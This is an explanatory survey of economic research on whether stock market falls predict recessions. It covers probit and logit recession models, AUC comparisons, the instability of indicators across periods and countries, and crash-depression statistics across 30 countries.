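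Many papers on stock regimes try to predict the market instead of the economy. Hamilton and Lin concluded that recessions are the main cause of changes in stock volatility, although their model also helped to identify and forecast economic turning points. Chauvet and colleagues observed in 2012 that most research at the scale of the business cycle tested whether economic data could predict stock volatility, and that only a small number of studies tested whether stock volatility could predict the economy.

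More recent work often uses economic and financial variables to forecast the stock market. Haase and Neuenkirch use 92 such variables to forecast bear markets, and *Predictability of Bull and Bear Markets* uses 115 to forecast regimes and returns in the S&P 500. The "stock market recessions" in the title of Haase and Neuenkirch's paper are bear markets, so a good score there means that the variables predicted falling share prices, not that falling share prices predict recessions.

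The probability that a recession month is volatile can be very different from the probability that a volatile month falls in a recession. In the model of Chauvet and colleagues, the low-volatility state has a 96.5% chance of lasting another month and the high-volatility state a 91.5% chance. By the formula above, the market is in the high-volatility state about 29% of the time. The US economy was in recession for about 16% of the months they studied. Even if 90% of recession months were volatile, only about 50% of volatile months (0.90 × 16 ÷ 29) would fall in a recession. The chance that a volatile month is soon followed by a new recession is lower still, because some of those months come late in a recession.

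## Recession probabilities estimated from stock returns

A regime model estimates the probability that the market is turbulent. To estimate the probability of a recession, researchers usually use a probit or logit model, a regression for events that either happen or don't. These models can use falls in share prices of any size, without a 20% threshold. They can also combine share prices with other indicators, so researchers can measure how much share prices improve forecasts based on the yield curve, and how far ahead.

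### From a stock return to a probability

A probit model combines the indicators into a single number, z, and then converts z into a probability:

z = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

probability of recession = Φ(z)

The x's are indicators, such as a stock return or the term spread, and a and the b's are coefficients. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z. A z of 0 gives 50%, −1 gives about 16% and −2 gives about 2%. In this model, the economy has a hidden level of weakness, equal to z plus a random shock, and is in recession whenever that level is above zero. If z is −1.5, a recession requires a shock above 1.5, which has about a 7% chance of occurring. Researchers choose the coefficients that make the actual record of recessions most likely.

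Nyberg (2008), in *Dynamic Probit Models and Financial Variables in Recession Forecasting*, gives these coefficients for monthly US data from 1972 to 1994:

z = −0.54 − 0.42 × US term spread − 0.38 × German term spread − 0.05 × R₂ − 0.10 × R₄ − 0.08 × R₆

The equation gives the probability that the economy is in recession in a given month. The spreads are in percentage points and date from six months earlier. R₂, R₄ and R₆ are the S&P 500's inflation-adjusted one-month returns from two, four and six months earlier. They are logarithmic, so −10 means a fall of about 9.5%. All the slopes are negative, so low spreads and falling share prices both raise the probability.

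The calculation takes three steps:

1. **Start from average conditions.** Nyberg's averages for 1971 to 2007 are 1.60 for the US spread, 1.22 for the German spread and 0.24 for the monthly return. They give z = −0.54 − 0.67 − 0.46 − 0.06 = −1.73, and Φ(−1.73) is 4%.
2. **Put in a fall in share prices.** Suppose the return four months ago was −10 instead of 0.24. This adds 0.10 × 10.24 = 1.02 to z, which becomes −0.71.
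3. **Convert z into a probability.** Φ(−0.71) is 24%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other returns, and for a US yield curve that is flat.

| Return four months earlier | Probability with the US spread at 1.60 | Probability with the US spread at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0.3% | 2% |
| +0.24 (average) | 4% | 14% |
| −10 | 24% | 49% |
| −24.8 | 78% | 93% |

With an average spread, a return of −10 raises the probability by 20 percentage points, but a return of +10 can lower it by only four, because the probability was already close to zero. The same fall raises the probability more when the yield curve is flat. The last row shows the worst month in Nyberg's data, the crash of October 1987. With average spreads, the equation gives a 78% probability of recession in February 1988, when the economy was growing.

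Because the equation has no terms for returns one, three or five months back, a return of −10 in January raises the probability to 11% for March, 24% for May and 18% for July but leaves April and June at 4%. Nyberg's autoregressive version adds 0.79 times the previous month's z to the current month's, so the effect of a fall fades gradually. In this version, the probability starts at about 0.5%, and the same January fall raises it to 10% for March, 6% for April, 17% for May, 10% for June and 14% for July. The autoregressive version also fits the past better, with a pseudo R-squared of 0.73 against 0.49. Another version, which includes whether the economy was in recession the month before, reaches 0.83, but much of that gain reflects the persistence of recessions, which last for several months.

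A logit model replaces Φ(z) with 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). Each extra point of z multiplies the odds of recession by e, or about 2.7. For example, a probability of 4% means odds of 1 to 24. One more point of z raises the odds to about 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Probit and logit models usually give similar probabilities when researchers fit them to the same data.

### What share prices add to the yield curve

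Estrella and Mishkin used probit models to compare how well 27 indicators predict whether the US economy will be in recession one to eight quarters ahead. Using quarterly data from 1959 to early 1995, they tried each indicator alone and together with the term spread, the ten-year Treasury yield minus the three-month rate. Their main measure of share prices was the quarterly growth of the New York Stock Exchange composite index.

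Their forecasts start in 1971 and are out of sample. To forecast the first quarter of 1971 four quarters ahead, they estimated the model on data up to the first quarter of 1970. They then moved forward one quarter at a time, re-estimating the model with each new quarter of data. To allow for publication delays, they entered GDP figures a quarter late and share prices immediately.

The table gives the pseudo R-squared at each horizon. A negative score means that the model did worse than a constant forecast.

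| Quarters ahead | Term spread alone | NYSE index alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.236 | 0.077 | 0.316 |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.075 | 0.367 |
| 4 | 0.295 | 0.016 | 0.274 |
| 5 | 0.155 | −0.022 | 0.161 |
| 6 | 0.141 | −0.015 | 0.120 |
| 7 | −0.052 | −0.018 | −0.126 |
| 8 | −0.205 | 0.028 | −0.501 |

Share prices alone forecast recessions better than the yield curve spread at one quarter ahead, but not at two to six. They also score higher at seven and eight quarters, but neither indicator forecasts usefully that far ahead. Adding share prices to the spread raises the score by 0.136 at one quarter, 0.080 at two and 0.039 at three. At longer horizons, it helps slightly at five quarters and makes the forecasts worse at the others.

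Beyond one quarter, share prices were the only indicators that consistently improved forecasts when added to the spread. One likely reason is that they move fairly independently of it, with a correlation of only 0.19. The inflation-adjusted monetary base forecast well on its own, but its correlation with the spread was 0.61, and adding it made the forecasts worse at every horizon after the first quarter.

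At one quarter ahead, however, a leading index built by Stock and Watson and a survey of purchasing managers predicted recessions better than the NYSE index, scoring 0.324 and 0.195 against 0.161. Adding GDP growth to the spread and the NYSE index raised the one-quarter score to 0.433 but made all the longer forecasts much worse. Estrella and Mishkin blame overfitting, in which extra variables improve a model's fit to past data but not its forecasts. Their clearest example is the extra yield on commercial paper (short-term company debt), which was significant in sample at one quarter but had no predictive power out of sample.

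The S&P 500 predicted recessions about as well as the NYSE index, while the much narrower Dow did worse. Price-earnings ratios and dividend yields were less useful than changes in the index itself.

The 1990–91 recession shows the advantage of estimating a probability instead of relying on a fixed threshold. The bear market rule narrowly missed that recession, while the two-quarter forecasts from a model combining the yield spread and the NYSE index peaked at about the right time. But the same model gave a false recession signal in 1988, after the 1987 crash, and the model with only the spread did not.

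Nyberg's later test shows a similar pattern. For forecasts from 1995 to early 2007, adding stock returns to the US spread raised the pseudo R-squared of the simple probit from 0.09 to 0.21 at one month ahead and from 0.09 to 0.12 at six months. At 12 months it stayed at 0.19. This period contains only one recession, so the test only weakly confirms the pattern.

### What an AUC of 0.96 means

Liu and Moench report the most impressive score for share prices. They tested monthly probit models on the period from September 1985 to December 2011. Their baseline used the current term spread and the spread six months earlier. They added other indicators to it one at a time, including the S&P 500's return over the past year.

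| Months ahead | Current spread | Current and earlier spread | Both spreads and the S&P 500 return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 at most |
| 18 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 at most |
| 24 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 at most |

The scores are out-of-sample AUCs. Liu and Moench report only the three best additions at each horizon. The S&P 500 return is not among them at 12 months or longer, so the last three rows give the third-best score as an upper limit on its score. At 12 months the best addition was the five-year Treasury yield minus the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the Federal Reserve steers. At 18 months it was margin debt, money that investors borrow from brokers to buy shares.

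Much of the rise from 0.56 to 0.96 at three months comes from the earlier spread. The yield curve tends to signal a recession about a year ahead and may have returned to normal by the time the recession is three months away. The contribution of share prices is therefore best measured by the rise from 0.77 to 0.96, which is still large.

However, these AUCs measure whether the model identifies months in recession, not whether it identifies the start of one. The test period has 316 months, of which the NBER places 34 in the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09. A three-month forecast for the fourth month of a recession is made in the first month, when the downturn has already begun.

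| Months ahead | Recession months forecast before the recession began | Recession months forecast after it began |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 25 |
| 6 | 18 | 16 |
| 12 | 28 | 6 |

Forecasting that the economy will stay in its current state is a simple benchmark for how well detection alone can perform. At three months, this benchmark correctly predicts 25 of the 34 recession months and wrongly predicts a recession in nine of the other 282. Its AUC is 0.85, higher than the 0.77 of the two spreads, but falls to 0.70 at six months.

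The model with share prices beat this benchmark, so detection alone can't explain its score. Suppose it ranked all 25 recession months that it forecast after the recession had begun above every month outside a recession. To score 0.963, it would still have to rank the nine that it forecast before the recession began above 86% of the months outside a recession, on average. At six months, the same reasoning gives at least 81% for the 18 recession months forecast before the recession began. The combination of share prices and the yield curve therefore gave some advance warning in these three recessions.

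But nine months from three recessions are too few to say how much. Even with a ranking of 86%, about 40 months outside a recession would look more dangerous than a typical month just before one. The three-month signal would also leave little time to act.

Liu and Moench compared about 25 indicators and picked the best by their scores in the test period itself, so luck may have helped the S&P 500 return rank first. Its lead at three months was large enough that luck probably explains only part of it. The comparison left out some indicators, such as building permits, because their original, unrevised figures did not go back far enough. In a separate comparison over the whole sample that included building permits, the S&P 500 return was not among the three best additions at six months.

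### Predicting the start of a recession

A more direct test of foresight is to predict only the start of a recession. The IMF economists Bluedorn, Decressin and Terrones (2013) did this for the G7 economies in *Do Asset Price Drops Foreshadow Recessions?* They used a logit model whose outcome is 1 if output per person peaks in the current quarter, so that a recession starts in the next one, and 0 otherwise.

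In a later article on the same work, Bluedorn and colleagues reported an AUC of about 0.8 when the model includes inflation-adjusted share prices. Because this score is in-sample, it is not directly comparable with Liu and Moench's 0.96, but it is the better guide to whether share prices can help predict a new recession. Share prices still had an effect after the researchers added the term spread, house prices, oil prices and a measure of expected market volatility, and the AUC barely changed.

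The choice of outcome affects a model's coefficients as well as its score. *Do asset price drops foreshadow recessions?* (Bluedorn, Decressin and Terrones 2016, the journal version) found that a model of new recessions predicted them better than a similar model fitted to all recession and expansion periods. The indicators that show a recession will continue are evidently not the same, or not as important, as those that show one is about to start.

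A recession starts in only about 4% of quarters, and the estimated probability can't fall much below that. As in the probit example, rising share prices therefore change the estimate very little, while large falls can raise it a lot. If the yield curve has also inverted and house prices are falling, the estimated probability of a recession is very high.

VoxEU's 2011 column *Do equity price drops foreshadow recessions*, which preceded the IMF paper, gives more detail on the size of the effect. Its logit model has three terms: the quarterly change in share prices, an indicator for a fall of 5% or more, and the product of the two. The last two allow large falls to count for more than small ones. The model excludes quarters when the economy was already in recession and the first quarter after each recession.

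In the United States and Britain, large falls did count for more. The average probability of a new recession was about 20% after a quarterly fall of 5% or more, and not significantly different from zero otherwise, so about four in five such falls came without a new recession. In France and Japan the relationship was roughly linear, with each 1% fall adding between 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points to the probability. Share prices did not help predict recessions in Canada or Germany, and in Italy they added nothing to other financial variables.

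The lead time is also short. The column uses the change in share prices during the quarter in which output peaks, so a forecaster can calculate the full change only when that quarter ends, just as the recession begins.

Bluedorn and colleagues report that their model clearly identified the recessions of 2007–09 in Japan and the four European economies, narrowly identified the one in the United States and missed the one in Canada. But they had fitted the model to data that included those recessions.

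### Two forecasts made at the time

Both approaches also produced forecasts before anyone knew the outcome. In August 2011, after share prices had fallen sharply, VoxEU put the probability that a new US recession would start that quarter at about 38%, more than eight times the historical average of 4.5%. No recession followed, but one such outcome does not refute the forecast, because a 38% probability implies that no recession is the more likely result. The forecast's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.38² = 0.144, compared with 0.002 for a forecast equal to the historical average.

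Nyberg published monthly US recession probabilities from several models in June 2008, almost six months before the NBER announced that a recession had begun. Each probability was based on financial data from six months earlier.

| Month | Spread only | Dynamic model | Autoregressive model | Autoregressive model with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 43% | 33% | 33% | 62% |
| January 2008 | 29% | 31% | 33% | 61% |
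| June 2008 | 12% | 26% | 31% | 43% |

The three models on the right also use stock returns and the German spread. The last one lets the effect of the US spread depend on whether the economy is already in recession.

The recession began in January 2008. The model with the interaction put the probability of recession above 50% for every month from August 2007 to February 2008, so its signal was correct but slightly early. The January forecast used data from July 2007, three months before the S&P 500 peaked, so the warning must have come mainly from the yield curves. Share prices could have mattered more in the June 2008 forecast, which used data from December 2007. For June, the model with only the spread put the probability at 12%, although the economy was in the middle of a long recession.

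For January 2008, four reasonable models that used much the same data gave recession probabilities from 29% to 61%. The choice of model therefore adds a good deal of uncertainty to any such estimate, beyond any error in the coefficients.

### Share prices against other indicators

Kelley, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, ranked 17 leading indicators, including share prices and the yield curve, by their AUC at each horizon up to 24 months, using US data since 1971.

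| Horizon | Best indicator | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 months | Conference Board's leading index | 0.97 |
| 4 to 9 months | Conference Board's leading index | Not stated |
| 10 to 13 months | Several, including the leading index and the term spread | 0.84 to 0.89 |
| 14 to 24 months | Term spread | 0.89, falling to 0.75 |

The S&P 500's 12-month change is among the indicators with generally lower scores, along with new orders, building permits and consumer confidence. This doesn't contradict Liu and Moench, who measured how much share prices add to the yield curve, because Kelley scored each indicator alone. An indicator that is mediocre alone can still improve a forecast based on the yield curve if it contains different information.

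Kelley also combined the indicators by counting how many of the 17 were past their own warning thresholds. An alarm raised when at least half were past them caught 83% of recession months nine months ahead, with false alarms in 15% of other months. Since recessions occupied 12% of months, about 43% of the alarms were correct. Requiring 80% of the indicators raises that share to about 54% but catches only 26% of recession months. The combined index passed the 50% line on data for December 2018, when the S&P 500 was completing a fall of 19.8%. That pointed to a recession in September 2019, but the economy did not peak until February 2020, when the pandemic arrived.

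The leading index at the top of Kelley's ranking comes from the Conference Board, a private business research organisation. It combines ten series, including share prices, new orders, building permits, jobless claims and an interest rate spread, so its high score partly reflects share prices and the yield curve.

The 0.97 probably overstates how well the index would have worked at the time. Its compilers chose the components because they had moved ahead of past recessions, and Kelley used revised data. Estrella and Mishkin tested an earlier version, compiled by the US Commerce Department, on forecasts from 1971 to 1995. It scored 0.121 one quarter ahead, less than the NYSE index alone, and did worse than a constant forecast at every longer horizon.

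The index's recent record is poor. The Conference Board (2026) considers a recession imminent or under way when both the index is falling at an annual rate of more than 4.3% over six months and a diffusion measure of how widespread the weakness is stands at or below 50. A decline of about 2.2% in six months meets the growth condition.

The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in November* (2023) reported that the index's annual growth rate had been around −8% since early that year, almost twice the rate of decline in the rule. The Conference Board (2026) reported that six-month growth turned positive in July 2026 for the first time in more than four years. The NBER has announced no recession in that time.

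Share prices also gave a false alarm in 2022, but they began to recover that October, well before the index stopped falling. In November 2023 they were its only positive component. In May 2026 the index rose 0.1%, and the Conference Board (2026) attributed the whole rise to financial components, especially share prices and the interest rate spread.

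## Whether a good record carries over to new periods and countries

Most of the share-price scores in the previous section come from the United States and from a few decades with few recessions. Stock and Watson ran the broadest test of whether an indicator that worked in one period or country keeps working in another, and found that past success was a poor guide.

### The same indicators in two periods

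Stock and Watson tested how well individual data series, mostly asset prices such as interest rates, share prices, exchange rates, house prices and gold, forecast inflation and output growth. They used quarterly data for 1959 to 1999 from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, with up to 43 series per country (up to 38 in their 2001 working paper).

Their benchmark was an autoregression, which forecasts growth only from its own recent past. The competing model adds one indicator:

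growth over the next year = constant + weights × recent growth + weights × recent values of the indicator + error

As Estrella and Mishkin had done for recessions, they made out-of-sample forecasts from 1971 on, re-estimating both models each quarter. They then compared the errors:

relative error = average squared error with the indicator ÷ average squared error of the benchmark

A score below 1 means the indicator improved the forecast. They calculated this score separately for 1971–84 and 1985–99. The table shows the scores for forecasts of GDP growth four quarters ahead, first for inflation-adjusted stock returns and then for an average of the forecasts from all the asset prices.

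| Country | Stock returns, 1971–84 | Stock returns, 1985–99 | Average of asset-price forecasts, 1971–84 | Average of asset-price forecasts, 1985–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.91 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Germany | 0.87 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 1.04 |
| Italy | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Japan | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Britain | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| United States | 0.82 | 1.65 | 0.76 | 1.01 |

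France has results for only one period, 1.00 for stock returns and 1.01 for the average.

In Canada, Germany, Japan and the United States, stock returns improved the forecasts in 1971–84 and made them worse in 1985–99. They made them worse in both periods in Italy and improved them in both only in Britain. For the United States, the benchmark's typical error in 1971–84 was 3.19 percentage points, and stock returns cut it to about 2.9. In the calmer years of 1985–99, the benchmark's error was only 1.31 points, and stock returns raised it to about 1.7. Growth continued after the 1987 crash, which probably explains part of the worse performance in the second period.

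The term spread's record carried over no better. Its US score was 0.48 in the first period, far better than that of stock returns, but worsened to 2.51 in the second.

### How little one period says about the next

Stock and Watson then pooled 211 asset-price forecasts of output, counting each combination of indicator, country and output measure (GDP or industrial production) separately.

| | Beat the benchmark in 1985–99 | Did not | Total |
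|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the benchmark in 1971–84 | 10% | 21% | 31% |
| Did not | 16% | 53% | 69% |
| Total | 26% | 74% | 100% |

About a third of the forecasts that beat the benchmark in the first period (10 of 31) also beat it in the second, compared with about a quarter of those that had not (16 of 69). If success in the two periods were unrelated, 8% of the forecasts would have beaten the benchmark in both, close to the actual 10%. The size of an indicator's advantage didn't carry over either, as the correlation between scores in the two periods was slightly negative.

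Scores also vary by luck, so Stock and Watson simulated 5,000 cases in which the relationship between indicator and outcome never changed, and measured how much the score moved between periods. The middle half of the simulated changes spanned 0.12, compared with 0.34 for the real ones. Luck alone can't explain the reversals, so the relationships must have shifted.

Of all the indicators tried for output, 44% passed a Granger causality test, which checks fit to past data and is the kind of test Farmer used to link share prices to unemployment. Only 12% beat the benchmark in both periods when forecasting two quarters ahead, and indicators that passed the test were no more likely to do so.

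### Why a signal stops working

An indicator's good record may not carry over, partly because recessions have different causes. Stock and Watson argue that the yield curve correctly predicted a slowdown in 1989, after the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates, but that the 1990 recession came mainly from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the reaction of US consumers. A model gives each indicator a weight that averages over past causes, but the next recession may have a new cause. They add that a failure is much easier to explain afterwards than to foresee.

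Central banks can change the relationship too. Suppose a 20% fall in share prices used to precede a drop of two percentage points in growth, and the central bank now offsets half of that drop. A model fitted to the earlier years will predict a slowdown twice as large as the one that occurs. Stock and Watson cite several studies finding that the Federal Reserve's conduct changed substantially between the 1960s and the 1990s, so a weight on share prices estimated across those decades mixes several kinds of policy response.

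Where the companies in a stock index earn their profits can also change. Suppose they earn 10% of their profits abroad in one decade and 40% in a later decade. If foreign profits halve while domestic profits hold steady, total profits fall by 5% in the earlier decade and 20% in the later one. The same fall in foreign profits therefore looks like a much stronger warning about the domestic economy in the later decade.

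Indicators chosen for their past record would tend to disappoint afterward even if nothing in the economy changed. A researcher in 1985 who published only the successful asset-price forecasts from the table above would have reported 31 out of every 100, and only ten of those 31 would have kept working. Stock and Watson had the same problem with an indicator of their own. In 1989 they singled out the gap between interest rates on short-term company debt and on Treasury bills as a strong predictor of output. The gap did not rise sharply before the 1990 recession, and it was small and falling when the 2001 recession began.

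Share prices are less exposed to this problem than most indicators, because economists had already listed them as a leading indicator in 1938. But researchers still choose which index, return window and threshold to report, and each choice makes it more likely that a good result is due to luck.

### Averaging many unreliable forecasts

Stock and Watson found one fairly dependable remedy, which was to drop the highest and lowest of the individual indicators' forecasts and average the rest. In the first table, the average of the asset-price forecasts beat the benchmark in nine of 12 cases, while stock returns did so in six. More importantly, its worst score was 1.04, compared with 1.65 for stock returns. For industrial production four quarters ahead, the average beat the benchmark in all seven countries in both periods.

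Averaging forecasts works when the indicators go wrong at different times and in different directions. Suppose share prices point to growth of 0.5%, the term spread to 3.5% and house prices to 2.6%, and growth turns out to be 2.5%. The average forecast is 2.2%, an error of 0.3 points. House prices alone would have been closer, but a forecaster would not have known that beforehand, and relying on share prices would have given an error of two points.

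For US GDP growth after 1985, the case that matters most here, the average scored between 0.96 and 1.01, depending on the horizon, so it avoided harm but added little. Most recession models combine share prices with the yield curve by putting both into one model, rather than by averaging separate forecasts. When Stock and Watson added other indicators to a growth model that already contained the term spread, every version did badly in the United States after 1985 because the spread itself had failed.

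### Forecasting growth and forecasting recessions

These results look much worse for share prices than those of Estrella and Mishkin, Liu and Moench, or the IMF economists, partly because the groups tried to predict different things. Stock and Watson forecast growth, and an error in a boom counts as much as an error of the same size in a slump. The US economy was in recession for only eight of the 180 months from 1985 to 1999, so the score of 1.65 mostly reflects how well stock returns predicted growth during expansions. An indicator that warned well of recessions but was noisy at other times would score badly on this test.

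The horizon matters too, because the table covers forecasts four quarters ahead, while Estrella and Mishkin's gains from share prices came mainly at one to three quarters. Stock and Watson also gave their benchmark a small advantage by using revised GDP figures, which forecasters did not have at the time.

So the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, but the warning about instability still applies to recession models. A forecast of a slowdown that doesn't come is close to a false alarm, and stock returns evidently produced many such forecasts after 1985. Recession models may well be as unstable as growth models, but this is harder to test because three US recessions began in 1971–84 and one in 1985–99, too few to compare a model's record in the two periods.

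### Tests that include 2020 and later

Three recent studies test US recession forecasts on periods that include the pandemic: *Forecasting U.S. recessions using over 150 years of data* (Bouri, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), *Real-time Prediction of the Great Recession and the Covid-19 Recession* (Chung, 2023) and *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (Billakanti and Shin, 2025). All three use monthly data and out-of-sample forecasts, but only Bouri, Gupta and colleagues compare the same model with and without share prices.

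| Study | Data | Period forecast | Months ahead | Score without share prices | Score with share prices | Data as first published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouri and colleagues | From 1871, four basic predictors plus stock market measures | 1900–2024 | 3, 6, 9, 12 | AUC 0.884, 0.790, 0.763, 0.737 | AUC 0.888, 0.819, 0.765, 0.736 | No |
| Chung | From 1967, 25 predictors | 2006–2021 | 1, 3, 6, 12 | Not tested | AUC 0.931, 0.927, 0.907, 0.816 | Yes |
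| Billakanti and Shin | From 1960, 122 predictors | 1990–2024 | 3, 6, 12 | Not tested | Precision-recall area 0.718, 0.370, 0.398 | No |

Using a century and a half of data, Bouri and colleagues started with a logit model containing the term spread, inflation, the short-term interest rate and whether the economy had recently been in recession, then added stock returns and their volatility, skewness and kurtosis. To prevent overfitting, they used a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. In the version shown in the table, which can drop a predictor altogether, share prices helped clearly only at six months.

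Even that gain is fragile. With a different penalty, which shrinks every coefficient but drops none, the model scored 0.818 at six months without share prices and 0.827 with them. Changing the penalty therefore changed the score about as much as adding share prices did. The test behind the gain's reported significance also treats months as independent, although the period contains only 23 new recessions by the NBER's dates. That is still many more recessions than in other studies, and the result agrees with earlier evidence that share prices help at short horizons.

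The design may hide some of the value of share prices at three months, because the model's inputs already include whether the economy was recently in recession. Much of what share prices can help a real forecaster detect is whether that is the case.

Chung used the data available in each month, including the NBER's recession dates as they stood at the time. The best model's one-month forecasts caught 17 of the 18 months of the 2007–09 recession. They missed both months of the 2020 recession, which share prices had not signalled in advance. The model also raised ten false alarms.

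One of the models chose its own predictors each month, which roughly shows at which horizons share prices mattered. It used the S&P 500 in 99% of its estimates of the current month and 83% of its forecasts three months ahead. It never used share prices for forecasts 12 months ahead, relying instead on the term spread and occasionally housing investment. These figures probably understate how useful share prices are, because Chung delayed every series by two months, which is realistic for payrolls or sales but unnecessary for share prices.

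Billakanti and Shin turned each of 122 series into a signal, 1 if it was unusually weak by its own history and 0 otherwise, and fed the signals into a logit model. This model beat both a logit model using the original values and XGBoost, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees. At a three-month horizon, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.718, compared with 0.501 for the other logit model, 0.584 for XGBoost and 0.086 for random guessing. The success of such crude signals fits the VoxEU finding that large falls in share prices matter more than small ones.

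Stock market series made up only 5% to 6% of the model's total weight in the year before each of the last four recessions, while interest rates and the labour market each made up about a quarter. A handful of the 122 series would get about 5% to 6% if all counted equally, so the stock market series mattered about as much as the average series. But a series can carry weight in a model without improving its forecasts. In Bouri and colleagues' study, one version of the full model used stock returns in every forecast 12 months ahead, yet adding the stock market measures hardly improved the scores at that horizon.

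Even the better model forecast poorly at longer horizons. Its Brier scores were 0.049 at three months, 0.082 at six and 0.087 at 12. A constant forecast of 8.6%, the true share of recession months in the test period, would have scored 0.078, although nobody could have known that share in advance. Another version, which first condensed the signals into a few common factors, did better at six months, with 0.063.

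### Machine learning and other countries

Some of the highest scores in machine-learning studies come from how researchers test their models. In the usual method, k-fold cross-validation, they divide the months into groups, fit the model on all but one group and test it on the remaining group. If the groups mix months from different years, the model may be tested on June 2008 after being fitted on May and July 2008. Puglia and Tucker (2020), in *Machine Learning, the Treasury Yield Curve and Recession Forecasting*, compared this with a stricter method that fits the model using only data from before the test period. They found that k-fold cross-validation made forecasts look too accurate and favoured machine learning, while the stricter method favoured the plain probit.

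Evidence from outside the United States also shifts over time. A 2011 VoxEU column found that share prices did not help to predict German recessions. *Predicting Recessions in Germany With Boosted Regression Trees* (Döpke, Fritsche and Pierdzioch, 2015) found that they had some predictive value and had become more important over time, while short-term interest rates had become less important. In its model, a rise in interest rates also increased the probability of recession more in a bear market than in a bull market. The two studies used different methods, so their disagreement may not reflect a change in the German economy.

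The widest recent comparison is *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds to assess recession risks in OECD countries* (Chalaux, Turner and Cassimon, 2025), from the OECD, a research organisation of mostly rich countries. It used random forests, which average the forecasts of many decision trees. Measures of current activity mattered most for forecasts of the next quarter or so, and credit and house prices mattered most further ahead. Models that pooled data from all the countries forecast better than models for single countries, but they rarely gave any country a high probability of recession. This may be why the OECD (2025) scored the forecasts with a warning threshold of 15% as well as 50%.

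## Stock market crashes, depressions and financial crises

Ordinary falls in share prices are a weak guide to ordinary recessions, but very large falls may be better evidence of severe downturns. The United States has had only two depressions since 1870, too few to test this, so researchers pool long records from many countries. Some study depressions, defined by how far output or consumption falls, and others study financial crises, defined by what happens to banks and currencies.

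### Crashes and depressions in 30 countries

Barro and Ursúa (2009), in *Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions*, call Samuelson's joke that the stock market predicted nine of the last five recessions "extremely clever and extremely misleading". Their data cover 30 countries, 20 of them OECD members, with 3,037 annual observations up to 2006. They count a crash when shares lose at least 25% over one or more years, after inflation and including dividends. They define a depression as a fall of at least 10% in consumption or GDP per person, and a major depression as a fall of at least 25%. In peacetime they average the falls in the two measures. In wartime they mostly use consumption, because military spending can hold up GDP while households grow much poorer. Britain had a depression in each world war when measured by consumption, but not when measured by GDP.

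Annual data leave out short crashes such as the US crash of October 1987, a prominent false alarm for the bear market rule, because US shares did not fall over that year as a whole. The data show only seven US crashes between 1869 and 2006, two of which came with depressions, in 1917–21 and 1929–33. Shares lost 49% in 1973–74 and 42% in 2000–02, but output and consumption fell by only about 2% in the first case and not at all in the second.

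The countries together had 232 crashes and 100 depressions. Barro and Ursúa matched a crash with a depression when the two overlapped or fell in adjacent years.

| | Depression | No depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 71 | 161 | 232 |
| No crash | 29 | No count | |
| Total | 100 | | |

Of the 232 crashes, 71 came with a depression, a precision of 31%. The hit rate, the share of depressions that came with a crash, is 71%. For major depressions, the precision is 10% and the hit rate is 92% (23 of 25). The later journal version, *Stock-market crashes and depressions* (2017), reports the same odds of a depression after a crash.

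The odds depend heavily on the size of the crash and on whether the country was at war.

| Crashes counted | Number | With a depression | With a major depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 25% or more | 232 | 31% | 10% |
| All, 40% or more | 124 | 40% | 15% |
| All, 50% or more | 79 | 48% | 19% |
| War, 25% or more | 40 | 73% | 45% |
| Outside war, 25% or more | 192 | 22% | 3% |
| Outside war, 40% or more | 98 | 30% | 4% |
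| Outside war, OECD members only, 25% or more | 118 | 17% | 2% |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% increases the precision from 31% to 48% but cuts the hit rate from 71% to 38%.

For a country at peace, the relevant probabilities are 22% and 3%. Wars destroy output and share values together, so a wartime crash may mainly reflect that the country is losing. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because the two world wars and the Great Depression account for 39 of the 71 matched cases, and many countries went through each of those at the same time.

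### How much a crash raises the odds

Barro and Ursúa put the average chance of entering a depression at 3.8% a year. They estimate that without a stock market crash, this chance falls to 1.0%, and the chance of a major depression falls from 0.9% to 0.07%.

The 1.0% appears to come from dividing the 29 depressions without a crash by nearly all the years in the sample, including the crash years. Dividing by the roughly 2,100 years with neither a crash nor a depression gives about 1.4%. That is still much lower than 3.8%, so a calm market is fairly reassuring. However, the calculation assumes that no crash will come during the year, which a forecaster can't know at the start of it.

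The 31% is also hard to compare with the 3.8%, because the first is a chance per crash and the second a chance per year. The average crash lasted 3.2 years, and the matching rule accepts a depression in an adjacent year, so each crash has a window of about five years in which a depression counts as a match. At 3.8% a year, the chance that a depression starts in any five-year period is about 18%. On this rough comparison, a crash raises the probability of a depression by a factor of less than two, rather than eight.

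### Whether the crash came first

A crash and a depression can be matched even if the crash doesn't come first. Barro and Ursúa report that crashes tend to come slightly earlier, apart from exceptional cases with measurement problems. Their list of matched cases gives the years of each crash and depression, so readers can check the timing.

| When the crash began | Matched cases |
|---|---|
| Before the year in which the economy peaked | 19 |
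| In the same year | 27 |
| After that year | 25 |

In about a third of the cases, the economy had already peaked before the crash began. Italy's economy peaked in 1939, for example, but its crash is dated 1944–45. Austria's depression ended in 1945, but the crash matched with it began in 1947. Counting only the 46 cases in which shares began to fall no later than the peak year reduces the precision from 31% to 20%.

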